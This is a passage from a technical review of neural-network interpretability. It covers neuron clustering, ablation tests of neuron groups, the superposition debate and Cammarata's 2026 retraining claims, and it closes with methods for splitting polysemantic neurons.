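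These results suggest that a designer should treat selective neurons near the output as more important than those in earlier layers. They also support using the neuron maps that Rauber and colleagues drew in 2016, since those maps show the last hidden layer.

### Whether neurons with similar activity have similar effects

A neuron map can only show groups with a shared role in the prediction if neurons with similar activity also have similar effects. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) examined this in networks with three convolutional and two fully connected hidden layers, trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters. They mapped the neurons so that those with similar activations across 9,984 test images sat close together. They then coloured the map separately by each neuron's activation on one example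 image, its class selectivity index, and the effect of removing it.

For the third colouring, they applied the form of the selectivity index to changes in accuracy:

(Δ₁ − Δ₂) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂)

where Δ₁ is the largest change in accuracy on any class, and Δ₂ is the average change on the others. The three colourings highlighted different sets of neurons for the same class. Meyes and colleagues concluded that no single measure is enough to describe a neuron's role.

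Their comparison is only suggestive, because they judged the maps by eye. The formula can also exaggerate tiny effects. If removing a neuron lowers accuracy on one class by 20 percentage points and on the others by 2 on average, the score is 18/22, or 0.82. If it lowers accuracy on one class by 0.20 points and raises it on the others by 0.19, the score is 0.39/0.01, or 39. Each position of a filter's activation map has its own point on the neuron map, but all the points from a filter share one ablation score, so some mismatch between position and colour is unavoidable.

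The same study provides evidence on Rauber and colleagues' suggestion that a class with few specialised neurons might be hard to recognise. On Fashion-MNIST, classes whose images were easier to separate tended to have more selective neurons, with a correlation of 0.61. The correlations for the other two datasets were 0.28 and 0.30. With just ten classes in each dataset, none of the three correlations was statistically significant.

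### Grouping by inputs and grouping by outputs

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) made a more rigorous comparison in *Clustering units in neural networks*. They trained 270 fully connected networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. They then grouped the neurons in each layer using "upstream" measures, which compare how neurons respond to the input, and "downstream" measures, which compare how neurons affect the output or the loss.

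One of the upstream measures is the absolute correlation |*r*|, which Rauber and colleagues used for their neuron maps. One of the downstream measures compares how a small change in each neuron would alter the class scores. If the layer feeds directly into those scores, this depends only on the neurons' outgoing weights. The similarity of two neurons with outgoing weights *u* and *v* is then

|*u* · *v*| / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

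which is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between the two lists of weights.

The two kinds of measure can disagree. Suppose the invented neurons P, Q and R each have weights of (1, 0, 0) for the scores of classes A, B and C, and S has weights of (0, 1, 1).

| Pair | Upstream similarity, \|*r*\| | Downstream similarity |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.2 | 1 |
| R and S | 1 | 0 |

P and Q respond to different images but raise the same class score. R and S carry the same information, but the network uses them for different classes.

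To form the groups, Lange and colleagues searched for the clustering with the highest modularity. Modularity is the share of all pairwise similarity that lies within clusters, minus the share expected by chance. Two completely separate clusters of equal size have a modularity of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The search also determines the number of clusters, which was rarely more than six.

The upstream measures usually agreed with one another about which neurons belong together, and so did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. This disagreement was already present in 500 untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. The networks were very small and the task was easy, but the result is a clear reason not to infer that neurons have a shared effect from their correlated activity.

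Dropout greatly increased modularity, especially for the upstream measures, but didn't change the number of clusters much. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought dropout would spread each function over many neurons. They concluded that dropout makes neurons within a cluster behave like near-copies, so the next layer still gets the information when one of them is off. Rauber and colleagues used dropout in all their networks, so some of the groups on their maps may consist of near-copies rather than neurons that "work together".

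### Removing clusters and random groups of the same size

The most direct test of a neuron group is to remove the whole group and compare the damage with that from removing other groups of the same size. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) did this in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* for clusters based on weights and on correlated activations, comparing each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

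After each removal, the researchers measured the fall in overall accuracy, to see how important the cluster is, and the gap between the most and least affected classes, to see whether the damage is class-specific. They then compared the cluster's result, *x*, with the average for its random groups, *μ*, by computing 2*x*/(*x* + *μ*). A value of 1 means no difference, and a cluster that does three times as much damage as the random average scores 1.5.

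The clusters closest to the neuron groups on a correlation map are those that the researchers formed from activations, one layer at a time.

| Network | Fall in overall accuracy, relative to random groups | Gap between classes, relative to random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.06 | 0.88 |
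| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.98 | 0.97 |

On average, removing a cluster did about as much damage as removing random neurons, but unusually many clusters ranked among the most damaging groups of their size. Hod and colleagues combined the ranks into a score that would be about 0.98 by chance, and these five networks scored between 1.31 and 1.69. The average damage can still be close to that from removing random neurons because other clusters did very little damage. Clustering can find some groups that are especially important to the network, but a designer can't assume that any given cluster is one of them.

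The per-class results are stronger evidence against the idea that groups have class roles. Removing a cluster usually spread the damage more evenly over the classes than removing random neurons did. The gap between classes was smaller for clusters than for random groups in all 20 combinations of network and clustering method.

This result doesn't rule out class-related groups near the output. Hod and colleagues combined results from many layers, including early ones that detect features common to many classes. They also left out the fully connected layers of convolutional networks, which Rauber and colleagues mapped. But the result does show that groups based on correlation don't generally have separate class roles throughout a network.

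The clusters tended to share visual features. For most combinations, the researchers could generate a single image that activated a whole cluster more strongly than they could for random groups. This is expected for clusters based on correlated activations, since neurons that activate together should respond to some of the same images. Clusters based only on weights often beat random groups too, though usually by a small margin.

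### Tests in vision transformers

Most of these experiments used convolutional or fully connected networks, but many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and repeatedly exchange information between them. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) traces the neurons in each layer that contribute most to a prediction. These neurons tended to be the same for images of the same class and similar for similar classes. Removing the neurons for one class would therefore probably affect similar classes too.

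*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) tests the effect of removing sets of connected neurons that represent a visual concept. In vision transformers, removing these sets lowered accuracy by 33.85 percentage points, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 0.81. This difference is much larger than the one Hod and colleagues found, but they clustered neurons by general similarity rather than searching for ones that respond to a particular concept.

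Melander and colleagues found that, in the deeper half of a vision transformer, the activity most strongly correlated with a class tended to work against that class. They used sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that break down a layer's activity into a few recurring patterns. For each class, they removed the pattern that correlated best with it and measured the effect on ten images of that class and ten of another class chosen at random. In the deeper layers, removing the pattern hurt the other class more, even though correlations with the classes grew stronger with depth.

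Clusters in the weights have a similar limitation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular but not its computation.

Removing a group of neurons related to one class can improve accuracy on other classes. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) identifies 26 neurons in an audio model that are specific to both classical music and jazz. Removing them affected classification more selectively than removing random neurons, but it also improved accuracy on country and pop. The model may have relied too heavily on these neurons and mistaken some country and pop songs for classical music or jazz.

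### What a designer can infer from a group

Before ablation, a designer knows only that a group's neurons respond similarly to the sampled images. This similarity is a good reason to check the neurons for redundancy and to look at what the images that activate them most strongly have in common. It doesn't justify calling them "the neurons for threes", even if they all have the same colour on a discriminative neuron map.

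Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, recommend deciding in advance what result would count against such a claim. Finding selective neurons is weak evidence, because they could exist without being useful. A stronger prediction is that removing neurons selective for a feature will reduce accuracy on images with that feature, and that the drop will be larger for more selective neurons.

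A designer can test a group's role by predicting that removing all its neurons will hurt classification of a particular class more than removing any of several random groups of the same size from the same layer. The test should use new images of every class. If there are 19 random groups, a group with no special role has a one-in-20 chance of doing the most damage. A designer who tests 20 groups with no special role should therefore expect about one to pass by chance.

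Removing single members as well as the whole group helps to distinguish several possibilities.

| Removing one member | Removing the whole group | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Little effect | No more damage than random groups | The network doesn't need the group, or other neurons can replace it |
| Little effect | One class loses far more than with random groups | The class depends on the group, but its members are backups for one another |
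| One class loses accuracy | The same class loses much more | The class depends on the group, and its members do partly different jobs |
| Several classes lose accuracy | Most classes lose similar amounts | The group detects features that many classes share |

In the second case, the designer could try keeping only some of the group's neurons. In the third, removing any of them is riskier. These conclusions apply only to the network as it stands, because other neurons can take over the role of the removed ones during further training. To make the layer permanently smaller, the designer has to retrain the smaller network and measure its accuracy on each class again.

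## Whether a single neuron is a meaningful unit

Every method described so far scores, groups or removes single neurons. If a network instead stores concepts in combinations of neurons, one neuron may contribute to several concepts and not fit into any single group. Researchers have disagreed about this since at least 2013. The argument restarted in October 2026, when a researcher behind the best-known evidence against treating single neurons as meaningful units withdrew that interpretation of it.

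### Concepts as directions

A layer's activations for one image define a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in this space corresponds to a weighted sum of neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature of the input, such as redness or a dog's snout, has its own direction. The layer's activations are then the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. A neuron is the direction along one axis, but a feature's direction doesn't have to lie along any axis.

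The invented neurons P and Q show why this matters for grouping. Rotating their two axes by 45° replaces them with two weighted sums.

| Image | P | Q | (P + Q)/√2 | (Q − P)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (class A) | 3 | 0 | 2.1 | −2.1 |
| 2 (class A) | 0 | 3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 to 6 (classes B and C) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The next layer loses no information, because its weights can be adjusted to undo the rotation. But the distances on the correlation map change. P and Q were each 0.37 from R, while the first replacement is at the same point as R and the second is at the maximum distance of 1. Rotating the axes can therefore change the groups on a neuron map without changing the network's predictions.

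The neurons' axes are a natural choice if the network's design distinguishes them from other directions. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. ReLU creates one because it acts on each neuron separately, setting negative values to zero, so no ReLU neuron could output the −2.1 in the table. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

### Superposition

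The superposition hypothesis explains why features might not line up with single neurons. A layer with *n* neurons can have only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network could therefore represent many more features than it has neurons. These features would interfere with one another, because each would slightly activate the directions of others. Elhage and colleagues argue that this interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

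"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrated the effect in a very small network that compresses five features into two numbers and then recovers them with ReLUs. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, in directions at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

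In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. A feature with a strength of 1 therefore also produces a reading of cos 72°, or 0.31, for each of its two neighbours, and −0.81 for the other two features. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU removes all four false readings. But if two features that aren't neighbours are present together, the reading for each is only 0.19, and the reading for the feature between them is 0.62. After the bias and ReLU, the network misses both features and detects a third that isn't there, so the arrangement works only if such features rarely occur together.

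If a classifier's hidden layers work like this, many of their neurons will be polysemantic. The features that share a neuron may have nothing in common except that they rarely occur together, so two neurons could have similar response profiles largely by accident. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

A polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose one neuron fires on cats and lorries, and another on cats only. The first is polysemantic, but there are only two features for two neurons, and the next layer can detect lorries by subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first's. A neuron can also seem polysemantic because it detects a single property that the observer hasn't thought of.

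### Random and rotated directions

If a single neuron is no more meaningful than a random weighted sum of neurons, the sum should be as easy to interpret. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by finding the images that produced the highest values for single neurons and for random weighted sums. In a network trained on MNIST, one neuron's top images shared a round lower stroke, and the top images for random sums also shared strokes or loops. The researchers found similar results with AlexNet and concluded that single neurons are no better than random weighted sums for studying what a layer represents.

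They judged this by eye from a handful of images per direction. Handwritten digits have few kinds of stroke, so almost any direction in a trained layer might select images that look alike. The images that activate a neuron most are also weak evidence of how it responds to other images, as the butterfly neuron in AlexNet showed.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, reached the opposite conclusion with a numerical test. They collected images in which people had labelled more than 1,000 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each filter, they marked the positions with the highest 0.5% of its activations and compared them with the area that each concept covers:

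overlap score = (area in both) / (area in either)

If a filter marks 60 pixels and a lamp covers 100, with 32 in common, the score is 32/128, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues called a filter a detector of its best-matching concept if the score over the whole dataset was above 0.04. They counted how many different concepts had a detector in the layer.

The test layer was the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, with 256 filters. After a random rotation of the axes, the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller falls. The rotated layer contains the same information, so the fall shows that the original axes are special. The threshold of 0.04 for counting as a detector is lenient and admits some poor ones, but it applied equally to both versions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended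 account, reports a significant fall in both of the networks it tested. It also found that the best single filter for a concept usually matched it better than the best rotated direction did.

The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. The images that most activate a random direction could look alike even if the direction matches no labelled concept across a large dataset. For convolutional filters, the second study provides much stronger evidence. Ablation experiments by Zhou and colleagues also support it: removing a single filter reduced accuracy on particular classes more than removing a rotated direction did.

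Fully connected layers may be different. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that many hidden neurons in these layers respond to a mixture of image types. When the researchers generated images to activate one of these neurons, they kept getting a blend of a yellow dog and a bathtub. Rauber and colleagues made their neuron maps from fully connected layers, so the rotation results for filters don't directly support those maps.

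### The neuron for cat faces and car fronts

A well-known polysemantic neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described it in *Zoom In* (2020), along with a car detector whose output seemed to spread over several dog detectors in the next layer. They took the spreading as evidence of superposition.

A neuron that responds to cats and cars might detect something they share, such as sleekness. If so, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets. Researchers can test this by generating many images that strongly activate the neuron and looking for those animals. *What are polysemantic neurons* reports that researchers who did this found only cats and cars.

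Cammarata now rejects both interpretations. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report, describes the new ones. Cammarata's team concluded that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. Fox faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat activate it, and round shapes suppress it. The supposed dog detectors respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera, including cars. Older methods for generating images tended to produce dogs because the training set contains so many of them.

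The two accounts of the cat-and-car neuron differ on whether it should respond to V shapes that are neither cats nor cars. The flames and spray support the new account, that the neuron detects V shapes. But if cats and cars activate it far more strongly than other V shapes do, "V shape" is still an incomplete description. A stricter test would also include car fronts without a V shape, which should not activate the neuron if the new account is right.

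### Retraining InceptionV1

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that faults in InceptionV1's architecture, not superposition, caused the network's unclear neurons.

To test this, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer techniques for helping deep layers learn, keeping the same network size and training images. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly understandable. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds.

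Another experiment looked for superposition where it seemed most likely. According to Leiphone, Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no shortcut connection, so all information has to pass through the ten neurons. All ten were understandable but broad, whereas superposition should have made each one respond to a jumble of features. One "curves and rings" neuron replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

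This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't always produce neurons that mix unrelated features, but it is weaker evidence against superposition in general. In the experiments by Elhage and colleagues, superposition appeared only when features were sparse, and curves are probably much more common in photographs than car fronts or dog snouts. Cutting a late layer to ten neurons would be a harder test. The small retrained networks partly provide that test, because their late layers are also narrow.

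Cammarata attributes most of the remaining odd combinations to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's responses spread during training from one thing to related things, and then to things related to those. In Leiphone's example, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Each step makes sense, although the first and last things have little in common. Neuron 460 may be a simple case, since it detects 3s but also fires on a 5 that looks like a 3.

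This explanation is risky because a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things. Watching a neuron at several points in training reduces the risk, because the intermediate responses have to appear in the right order. Cammarata did this for some of the least clear neurons in the original InceptionV1 and found that their responses spread to closely related images. Comparing these chains with ones people invent for randomly paired images would show how much the explanation rules out.

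### Consequences for width and architecture

Designers would respond differently to a mixed neuron depending on which account they accept. If superposition is the cause, the layer has too few neurons for its features, and the obvious remedy is to widen it. If Cammarata is right, a layer near the output that is full of confusing neurons suggests a fault in the architecture, which extra width may not correct. A layer whose neurons are clear but coarse may need more neurons, but only if the network has to distinguish the classes they lump together.

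The neuron that trucks and cars share in Liu and colleagues' narrowest CIFAR-10 network seems to fit Cammarata's account, because the two classes are related. A neuron shared by trucks and frogs would have suggested superposition. One neuron is weak evidence, but a designer could check whether the classes in each impure cluster have something visible in common.

Widening a layer can produce more neurons that detect specific concepts without making the network more accurate. Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected hidden layers and widened its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 filters. Detectors appeared for many more concepts, but accuracy was half a percentage point lower than in the standard network. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 filters, didn't significantly increase the number of concepts.

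Improvements to training don't always make neurons easier to interpret. Batch normalization slightly raised the accuracy of Bau and colleagues' AlexNet, from about 50.0% to 50.5%, but significantly reduced the number of concepts that had a detector neuron. They suggest that it lets the layer's axes rotate more easily during training. But a ResNet had detectors for more concepts than VGG, GoogLeNet or AlexNet, although ResNets use batch normalization, so several architectural changes together can evidently have a different effect from one alone. A designer who wants interpretable neuron groups would do better to count the detectors in each candidate design than to assume that the more modern one has more.

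### Evidence from language models

Most of the 2026 dispute concerns language models. Their MLP layers resemble the fully connected layers of a classifier, except that their neurons can have strong negative activations as well as positive ones. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimates that, in one such model, about 90% of these halves have one main function.

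Three other studies support the use of neurons:

- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role with by far the largest effect, though some were genuinely polysemantic.
- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, examined what each neuron adds to the model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
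- Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied transcoders, which are additional networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using features that are rarely active. In late layers, features that closely matched a single neuron accounted for more than half of all feature activations. The other features varied more from one training run to another.

The Anthropic study found a neuron that pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the Gospel writer. This neuron would count as polysemantic if classified by its activations, but as having a single role if classified by its effects. Lange and colleagues also found that groupings by input and by output disagreed.

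Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that a neuron's strongest activations were about as consistent in meaning as those of a transcoder feature, but its weaker ones were much less consistent. Correlations and class averages use all of a neuron's activations, so they may mix a clear main role with less coherent weak responses.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Cammarata and Tigges, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An analyst would therefore have more neurons to follow in a larger model, even if each were easy to understand. But the higher count doesn't show that the neurons are polysemantic.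 If neurons in larger networks are more specific, as Cammarata reports, those networks would probably need more of them at once to represent the same text.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that a description which works on ordinary text may fail on gibberish or on prompts written to make a model misbehave. Image classifiers have the same problem. A neuron that seems to have one role on the test set could respond to something quite different in other photographs.

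Superposition might also affect some parts of a network and not others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the running total to which each layer adds its output, but not in the MLP neurons. ResNets also keep a running total through their shortcut connections. If the same difference holds there, filters inside a block would be safer to group than the channels that carry the total between blocks.

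Analysts who study directions instead of neurons can't assume that each direction has one meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied.

### Neurons matched across networks

A neuron that appears in several independently trained networks is less likely to be an accident of one training run. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for such neurons in language models and in image models with up to five billion weights. They ran the same inputs through two models and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each has its highest correlation with the other.

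The number of matched neurons grew with the size of the models, but more slowly than the total:

matched neurons = *c* × (total neurons)^*α*

The exponent *α* was between about 0.5 and 0.7, and *c* depends on the models. With *α* = 0.6, ten times as many neurons give about four times as many matches, so the share of neurons that match falls by about 60%. Untrained networks had few matches and no clear trend. The matched neurons became more selective in larger models, while the others remained less selective.

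The growing set of selective, repeatable neurons supports the study of single neurons, but the less selective remainder grows even faster, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nearly all neurons are clear. However, a neuron without a match in another network isn't necessarily polysemantic. One network might have separate neurons for vans and saloons, while another has separate neurons for the fronts and sides of cars. All four neurons would have clear roles, but none would closely match a neuron in the other network.

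None of the image models was an ordinary classifier, so the exponents may not apply to one. But a designer could easily use the matching method by training the same classifier twice from different starting weights and matching the neurons in the layer of interest. A group of mostly matched neurons probably reflects the images and the task, while a group of unmatched neurons may disappear the next time the designer trains the network.

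### One group, several groups or a split neuron

If Cammarata is right about most neurons, placing each neuron in one group is a reasonable simplification. Correlation maps and K-Means both do this, and a discriminative neuron map gives each neuron one colour. The groups will be broad in a narrow layer and more specific in a wide one. The few neurons with several roles will still be misplaced, so an analyst should inspect the images that activate a neuron most strongly before removing it.

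If features are spread over many neurons, groups have to overlap. NeurFlow allows this by grouping a neuron's image patches. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) describes another method, developed for language models, that approximates the activation table as a product of two smaller tables. The first gives the weight of each neuron in each group, and the second gives the non-negative strength of each group on each input. A neuron with an activation of 3 on cats and 2 on lorries could have a weight of 3 in a cat group and 2 in a lorry group. A designer who sees only the cat group might remove the neuron as a duplicate of another cat detector and lose accuracy on lorries.

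A third option is to split the neuron before grouping. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, assume that a polysemantic neuron has different sources of input for each of its roles. Their method has four steps:

1. It finds the 100 images that activate the neuron most.
2. For each image, it calculates how much each neuron in the previous layer contributes, by multiplying that neuron's activation by the sensitivity of the later neuron to it.
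3. It uses K-Means to divide the images into clusters with similar lists of contributions. Each cluster defines a "virtual" neuron.
4. It assigns any new image to the virtual neuron whose average list of contributions is closest.

Suppose a neuron in the next layer outputs P + Q. Its activation is 3 on both images of class A, so the activation doesn't distinguish them. But the contributions from P and Q are (3, 0) for image 1 and (0, 3) for image 2, so the method would split this neuron in two.

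Whether the split is an improvement depends on the images. If image 1 showed a cat and image 2 a lorry, the split would separate two unrelated roles. But if P and Q detect two styles of class A, the split would hide that the neuron detects the whole class.

Dreyer and colleagues applied the method to the second-to-last layers of three ResNets trained on ImageNet. It split one neuron into virtual neurons for lipsticks and boars, and another into virtual neurons for bird wings and white spots on dark round objects. Other neurons had a single role, such as detecting lines or the structure of coral. The researchers assessed the splits by measuring the similarity of image patches with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Patches were more alike within each virtual neuron, and differed more between virtual neurons, than when the researchers clustered the images by the whole layer's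 activations. Those activations also reflect objects irrelevant to the neuron, such as an aeroplane above the vegetation that the neuron detects.

K-Means with two clusters splits every neuron, even one with a single role, so an analyst has to check whether the two sets of patches differ before counting them as separate roles. The study also doesn't test whether the virtual neurons have different effects on the predictions. Unrelated inputs can have the same effect, as they do for the "John" neuron.

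An analysis can assign a virtual neuron to a neuron group, but a designer can't remove a virtual neuron on its own. The lipstick and boar roles share one set of weights and one output channel, so deleting the filter removes both. To separate them in the network, the designer would have to add a filter and retrain, and the roles might not divide in the same way.
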